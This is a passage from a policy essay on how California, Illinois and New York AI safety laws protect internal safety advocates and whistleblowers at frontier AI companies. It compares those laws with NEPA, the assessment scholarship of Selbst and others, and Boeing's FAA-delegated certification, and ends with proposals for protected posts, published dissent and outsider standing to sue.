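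The government's fine for retaliation is much weaker, at most $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI, or 0.002 per cent of $500 million. The Institute also found that employees may use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Employees who make an honest but poorly supported report could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if a manager identifies and punishes them.

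SB 53's new section also protects employees only when they disclose to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to reporters or advocacy groups, so it would not protect an AI researcher who gave a document to a campaign group, as Jeff DeBonis did with his opinion on a timber sale. The state has a good argument for the restriction, since a leaked document about a model's abilities could help an attacker. But the restriction separates insiders from outsiders, who needed each other in Taylor's account.

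Critics have concentrated on what staff may report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights, but finds the protections inadequate. *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends protecting reports of danger to public safety, health or national security however the harm might arise. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, read literally, the California threshold would exclude a risk of 49 deaths. Having to estimate the number of deaths deters an employee who is deciding whether to risk a career, though lawyers may think the exclusion unlikely to matter because a danger that large rarely comes with an exact number.

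Illinois copied much of California's section but left out its provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary orders. An employee there would probably rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 315 extends to good-faith reports of violations of SB 315. New York's law has no whistleblower section, but some New York staff may be better protected than their colleagues in California. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and reports of a serious danger to even one person. It helps people whose employment falls under New York law, so it is probably of little use to a researcher in San Francisco who works on a model sold in New York.

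### When a company holds a model back

Suppose the executive in the invented case listens to the biologist and postpones the release for two months. Outsiders would find it hard to learn why. The state laws require a public report only when a company releases a model, so a company that delays or abandons one does not have to publish anything about it. If employees have been using the model internally, the state may receive a confidential summary of the risk. The only public account would probably be the company's own announcement, and the company has good reason to attribute the delay to caution even if the model was also too expensive to run.

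Outsiders could still look for signs of what caused the delay. A legal duty is the most likely cause if the framework already in force required the delay and the company did not try to rewrite it. The biologist's judgement is more likely if the framework left room to proceed and records show that she objected before anyone outside the company knew of the problem. If the company changed course only after a news report, publicity probably mattered most. Commercial interest would be hard to rule out in any of these cases. A company might delay a dangerous model because it feared a disaster that would ruin its business, in which case the biologist would have prevailed by giving managers a commercial reason to agree with her.

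Illinois's audits will help with some of this. Each report must describe material departures from the law's requirements and the company's reasons for them. An auditor who reads the records of several releases might learn whether managers usually accept safety staff's advice. But the law requires auditors to explain failures to comply, not cases where a good assessment led the company to hold back a model. Unless auditors choose to report those cases, there will be no public record of the staff's successes.

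Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about whistleblower complaints from covered employees. A small number of complaints will be as hard to interpret as the lack of complaints at the Gulf of Mexico office before the oil spill, because employees may stay silent when they are content, afraid or absorbed into the organization.

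Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold need not publish a framework or assess catastrophic risk. There will probably be too few companies to compare them reliably with those above it, and the two groups will differ in much more than their legal duties. Following individual companies over time may be more useful. If safety staff at a company start to win arguments they used to lose, and this happens soon after Illinois's audits begin, while the company's competitors and products stay much the same, it would be reasonable to credit the law with some of the change. To establish that, researchers would need the dates and contents of internal objections, which no state requires companies to publish.

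## Public agencies and private companies as employers of internal advocates

The state AI laws leave companies to assess their own models, much as NEPA left the Corps of Engineers to assess its own dams. But nearly all the evidence for Taylor's argument comes from public agencies. Even if a company hires a specialist who knows as much as a Forest Service biologist and cares as much about the harm, it may give that specialist less protection for objecting, give outsiders fewer documents to read, and face fewer outsiders with any right to intervene.

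### Why the law needs the companies' help

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, examined how companies would respond to assessment duties in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). An algorithmic impact assessment covers software that makes or guides decisions about people. His examples of harm are a hiring program that discriminates, a refusal of credit that nobody can explain, and an unsafe medical tool. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, its builders could estimate them but have little incentive to try, and the public has no other way to find out. He thinks such software meets all three conditions, so a law has to draw on what the companies know.

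That dependence lets managers decide what their staff look for and how hard they look. Selbst expects them to decide in ways that protect profits and avoid liability. He distinguishes two aims of an assessment law. The first is to make developers consider harm early enough to change the design, which he thinks will work only in companies that feel a social obligation. The second is to produce a record of decisions and the reasons for them, which officials can use when they write later rules. He thinks the second aim can succeed even if many companies cooperate grudgingly, because officials can learn from incomplete records.

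Taylor's argument is about changing designs, so Selbst's expectations weigh against it, at least in the short term. Selbst does allow that assessments might eventually help make the whole industry more accountable, which would be a form of agency learning. He was predicting how companies would respond to a kind of law that hardly existed in the United States, partly from how they had responded to other laws. He may also have been too hopeful about the records, because a company that fears liability has the most reason to write little when the harm is serious, and so its records could be thinnest where officials most need them.

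In an August 2021 draft of the article, Selbst draws on Lauren Edelman's work on employment discrimination to explain how companies can bend a law without openly breaking it. Legislators write an ambiguous duty, and companies respond by appointing officers, opening offices and running training. Their staff begin to discuss the duty in terms of business risk, or promote diversity as profitable, and talk less about discrimination. Judges eventually accept the offices and training as proof of compliance, whether or not the workplace has become fairer. An AI developer could likewise point to its safety team as proof of compliance, even if no manager had ever taken the team's advice.

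Edelman made an exception for compliance staff who believe in the law's purpose and act as activists, because they can make compliance offices effective. Selbst also cites Michael Madaio and colleagues, who found that companies' efforts to make AI fair often depended on passionate individuals and had no settled process. In Taylor's account, a legal duty produces internal advocates, whereas in this one their presence or absence beforehand determines whether the duty achieves anything. An assessment law might therefore do the most good in companies that already have advocates and need the law least.

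Selbst's main remedy in the draft is to state minimum results precisely, because companies can reinterpret only what a law leaves vague. The viability rule gave the Forest Service's biologists such a standard. Selbst admits that the more a law relies on fixed standards, the more companies treat the regulator as an opponent and do only what the standards require.

Companies can also gain leeway by choosing what to measure. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) warns that the impacts in an assessment are proxies for harm, and may come to suit the organization while having little to do with what happens to people. For example, an AI developer might count the dangerous requests its filters block, when the harm depends on the few they miss. *Assembling Accountability* (Moss and colleagues, 2021) also warns against relying by default on self-assessment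 and narrow technical measures. An internal advocate can object to a poor measure, but only if the company consults them before adopting it.

### A proposal for public agencies

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a framework for government agencies and compared it to environmental impact assessment. It was published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's online summary, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, each agency would assess how the automated decision systems it used or planned to use affected fairness, justice and bias. It would also let outside researchers review the systems and give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment. The AI Now Institute wanted agencies to begin assessing a system before they acquired it, disclose it to the public, take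 comments, and renew the assessment later.

These steps would recreate most of what outsiders can do under NEPA and bring in researchers with technical knowledge that ordinary commenters often lack. In his draft, Selbst explains why proposals modelled on NEPA tend to concern the public sector. Americans expect their government to act openly and to hear people before it decides, and they tolerate slow procedures from it. Companies can claim trade secrets, and they might write vaguer assessments if a law forced them to publish. As a customer, an agency can also refuse to buy a system that the seller will not explain.

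Selbst compares two other models. European data protection law requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data and to work with regulators, but not to publish even a summary. Canada's government gives its agencies a questionnaire of about 60 items, mostly multiple choice, and requires more safeguards as the score rises. Selbst dislikes closed questions because they can reveal only problems somebody has already thought of. They are also probably less likely to bring in the internal advocates Taylor describes, because an agency can fill in a form without hiring anyone new, whereas an open question about how a system might harm people may need a specialist to answer.

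The AI Now Institute has become wary of relying on methods such as audits to control companies. In a later analysis, it warns that audits could entrench the technology industry's power and distract from structural remedies, and that the industry is already taking a leading role in auditing AI. Illinois lets each developer choose its own auditor, which lends some support to this warning.

### How the employers differ

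Public employees clearly have more job security than private ones. A federal agency generally needs a stated reason to dismiss a career employee, who can appeal, while most American companies can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. A company could dismiss a safety researcher who keeps raising doubts but has reported nothing that a whistleblower law covers. Agencies can still make life unpleasant for employees, as Monnett found when he lost his research. But Sweeney stayed at the Corps after challenging its figures, whereas a company might have dismissed him once his model became inconvenient. The Forest Service's recent losses suggest that public jobs are less secure than they were.

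Outsiders can also learn more about what happens inside an agency than inside a company. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover private companies, and an agency defending a NEPA case has to show the court the record behind its decision. Agencies can withhold some internal discussion, as the Minerals Management Service did with its scientists' emails. A company can withhold nearly all of a specialist's work unless a law or a court requires its release.

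Outsiders' right to sue depends less on who employs the specialist than one might expect. Selbst notes that companies have carried out environmental assessments for as long as government has, because courts applied NEPA to private projects that needed federal money or permits. Because a court may hold up a mining company's permit, the company's biologist can benefit from the threat of a lawsuit much as a ranger's biologist can. None of the state AI laws requires a developer to obtain a permit before releasing a model, so a court has no comparable approval to hold up.

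Agencies and companies also have different missions. The law requires the Forest Service to manage its land for wildlife as well as timber, so a biologist who defends owls is defending part of the agency's mission. Safety staff at a company will often have to show that a harm would lose the company customers or money, or damage its reputation. In his draft, Selbst cites Ari Waldman's finding that companies take data security more seriously than consumers' privacy because security has a clearer effect on profits. But he also notes that agencies reinterpret other policies to fit their main mission. The Corps similarly treated environmental work as a source of new projects.

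Competition may matter more than the profit motive. The Corps could reconsider damming the Cossatot without losing the project to a rival, whereas a company that postpones a product may lose customers to competitors. Selbst describes a study of trucking which found that, without regulation, firms in highly competitive industries face little social pressure to improve their environmental performance. Companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to do more than the law required. An AI developer with plenty of money and a reputation to protect may likewise find it easier to listen to its safety staff than one struggling to survive.

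Company employees can often leave more easily than agency employees. A fisheries biologist who wanted to influence a national forest had one obvious employer, while AI researchers with scarce skills can move to a competitor or a university. Managers therefore have reason to keep these researchers content, and the researchers risk less by objecting. This helps safety staff only if the company would struggle to replace them, or if the engineers who build the models would leave with them. Easy departure can also prevent a company from learning, because the people who object most may go first, leaving few colleagues to teach newcomers. High turnover caused the same problem at the Arctic drilling office.

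Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares. An employee whose shares rise when a product succeeds has a personal reason to believe that the product is safe, which a government biologist on a salary did not have. Employees who would forfeit some of their shares by leaving have another reason to keep quiet. But someone who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to object or resign.

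A public resignation can embarrass a company in front of customers, legislators and potential recruits. Public servants can embarrass their agencies the same way, as Mumma did when he retired and testified to Congress, but a company that hires from a small profession may have more to lose. An employee can resign only once, however, and then loses access to the company's test results. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent them from sharing the evidence that would persuade outsiders.

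Professional networks could help in either setting by giving specialists a standard to cite that their employer did not write. Selbst suggests that people with the same training carry practices from company to company and that companies copy respected rivals, so a few conscientious companies could eventually raise standards across an industry. Edelman and Waldman appear to think that this copying spreads empty procedures. Which effect prevails may depend largely on what companies copy. A shared test of whether an AI model helps people make a pathogen would be more useful to safety staff than a shared template for a safety framework, because a manager cannot pass the test just by filling in a document.

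### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Boeing employs people whose job is to represent a regulator inside the company. Before Boeing can deliver an airliner, the aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, typically lets the manufacturer issue these certificates. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorizes a unit of Boeing employees to inspect aircraft and certify them on its behalf. Some of these employees, known as authorized representatives, check for the FAA that new designs comply with its requirements.

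Boeing's internal advocates differ from Taylor's specialists because the law expressly creates their role and they can refuse to approve an aircraft, whereas a Forest Service biologist could only advise. They did not do well despite this authority, which suggests that formal power is not enough.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months before publishing *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It obtained about 600,000 pages of records, held two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not a bipartisan account. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), they blamed production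 pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation" and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

The authorized representatives at Boeing had a conflict of interest. AirInsight, an aviation commentary site, reports that the committee documented several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. Some had raised concerns inside Boeing. Elizabeth Pasztor, the unit's lead administrator, was also vice president for safety, security and compliance at Boeing's airliner business, so a company executive was in charge of the people who represented the regulator.

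A House committee found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The experts worked for a public agency with a statutory safety mission, but their managers still sided with the company. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulatory system was flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

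Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit. The FAA later alleged that employees in two units had reported to unapproved managers between November 2017 and July 2019, and that managers outside the units had pressed or interfered with members between September 2018 and May 2019. Both crashes happened during the second period, but the FAA had already approved the aircraft, so these allegations cannot explain the approval. They suggest that managers kept up the pressure even after the first crash.

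The FAA proposed a penalty of about $1.07 million for these violations and another $184,522 for an incident in February 2020. Boeing settled both cases for $1.21 million, according to the FAA, or about 97 per cent of what the agency had sought.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight with 177 people on board, none of whom was seriously injured. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits. In September 2025 the FAA said that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off on another 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. That aircraft did not meet the applicable standards, according to AVweb's *Boeing's $3.1 Million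 FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

The FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for this and hundreds of other violations, the most the law allowed. Boeing paid in January 2026, but according to AVweb, the public learned of the payment only when Reuters reported it later. The amount was a small fraction of the price of one airliner, and fines like this probably give managers little reason to stop interfering with the unit, especially if few people hear about them. Shepardson (2025), in *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*, also reports that a government watchdog had found that the FAA could not resolve allegations of undue pressure on employees acting on its behalf.

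The FAA's control over certificates was a stronger sanction. By September 2025 its own inspectors were checking every 737 MAX and 787 before it received a certificate, and the FAA had limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month since early 2024. From 29 September it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The aviation magazine FLYING reports that the FAA has since lifted some production limits and restored Boeing's full responsibility for certificates.

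Researchers could use the alternate weeks to test the arrangement by comparing later defects in aircraft that Boeing's representatives certified with those in aircraft that FAA inspectors certified. A higher defect rate in the aircraft Boeing's representatives certified would suggest that the representatives were still under pressure or lacked the FAA's independence. Similar rates would be less informative, because representatives who knew the FAA was watching may have been unusually strict.

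Boeing needs a unit member's signature before it can deliver an aircraft, which gives the member influence but also gives managers a reason to apply pressure. In the invented timber sale, the biologist's sentence about the hawks had the same two effects, but the ranger could lawfully overrule the biologist. A Boeing manager who wanted a certificate had to persuade or intimidate the person signing it. Giving AI safety staff the power to block a release would probably bring them more pressure too, so a law that granted this power would also need to protect them.

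### Protected posts and direct lines

A law could protect safety staff by making them hard to remove. It could require an AI company's board to approve the dismissal of its head of safety and tell the regulator why. This would give company staff some of the security that career civil servants have traditionally had. The 2007 privacy bill would similarly have required Homeland Security to report the removal or transfer of its privacy officer. But employers can also weaken advocates without removing them. Boeing, by the FAA's account, had unit members report to unapproved managers, and the Interior Department gave Monnett unrelated work. The protection would therefore also have to cover duties, pay and reporting lines, and someone outside the company would have to check them.

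A protected post does not prevent co-optation. A chief executive could fill it with someone who rarely disagrees, and the law would then make that person hard to replace. Letting the regulator or independent directors help choose the head of safety might help, but it could also isolate that person from the teams that build the models. Kelly's success at Homeland Security came partly from placing people inside the department's own teams.

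Another option is to let internal advocates report directly to the regulator. Boeing's representatives already acted on the FAA's behalf, yet some did not pass on what they knew, which suggests that a right to contact the regulator is not enough. A personal duty to report certain findings might work better, partly because an employee could tell an angry manager that the law required the report. The state AI laws put their reporting duties on the developer, so a researcher who finds a problem must persuade the company to report it. Even a personal duty would depend on a regulator willing to act. The FAA managers who overruled their own experts might also have dismissed similar warnings from Boeing's staff.

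A reporting line to the board depends less on the regulator, but directors answer to shareholders. They may still take a longer view than a product manager with a launch date to meet, and a written warning makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know of the danger. Directors could affect a release only if they heard the objection beforehand, which California's quarterly reports do not ensure.

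### Published dissent

Requiring companies to publish staff dissent would improve the records that Selbst considers the most useful product of an assessment law. A developer would attach a staff biologist's disagreement to its assessment summary, and the executive who approved the release would have to respond to it. NEPA already gives agencies some reason to respond to their specialists, but the state AI laws give companies much less.

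Such a rule could also help staff who never intend to become whistleblowers. The biologist in the hypothetical release could record a professional disagreement without first estimating whether the danger might kill 50 people. Auditors could later check whether the executives' reasons had held up. Companies would also have to record the objections that executives accepted, because otherwise outsiders would see only the ones they rejected.

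For security reasons, a company might have to give parts of a dissent only to the regulator. Managers would also have a reason to keep disagreements unwritten, because a written dissent could become evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce that incentive by barring these dissents from court, but injured people would then lose some of the best evidence of what the company knew, and that loss seems too great. Legislators would do better to forbid managers to discourage written objections, though this would be hard to enforce in private conversations.

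### A right to sue for outsiders

Giving outsiders standing, the right to bring a case, would come closest to recreating the role of Taylor's litigants. Federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they face a particular, fairly immediate injury. People who canoe on a river can explain how a dam would harm them, but someone who fears that a model will help a terrorist shares that fear with everybody else and may be unable to show a personal injury in time to prevent it.

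State courts can have looser rules about who can sue, so a state could let more people do so. It would then have to guard against competitors who sued to delay a rival's product, much as project sponsors now use NEPA's deadlines to hurry an agency. Companies might also share less useful information if they expect their assessments to become evidence against them, as Selbst's argument for cooperation implies. But Taylor's case for litigation implies that managers who don't expect this will pay less attention to their staff. Legislators may have to accept some loss of candour to give managers a reason to listen.

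A narrower right might limit that loss. A law could let outsiders ask a court to order an assessment that a company had never done, or to make a regulator explain why it had not acted on a complaint. Judges would not have to decide whether a model was safe. The outcome of the Oregon logging case also depended on missing analysis.

This right to sue would work best for models that companies release, because outsiders would know that a model existed and could look for the summary of its assessment. Outsiders might not know about a model that a company used only internally. The company's staff would know, but if they could not lawfully tell the people with a right to sue, the alliance Taylor described would still be missing.
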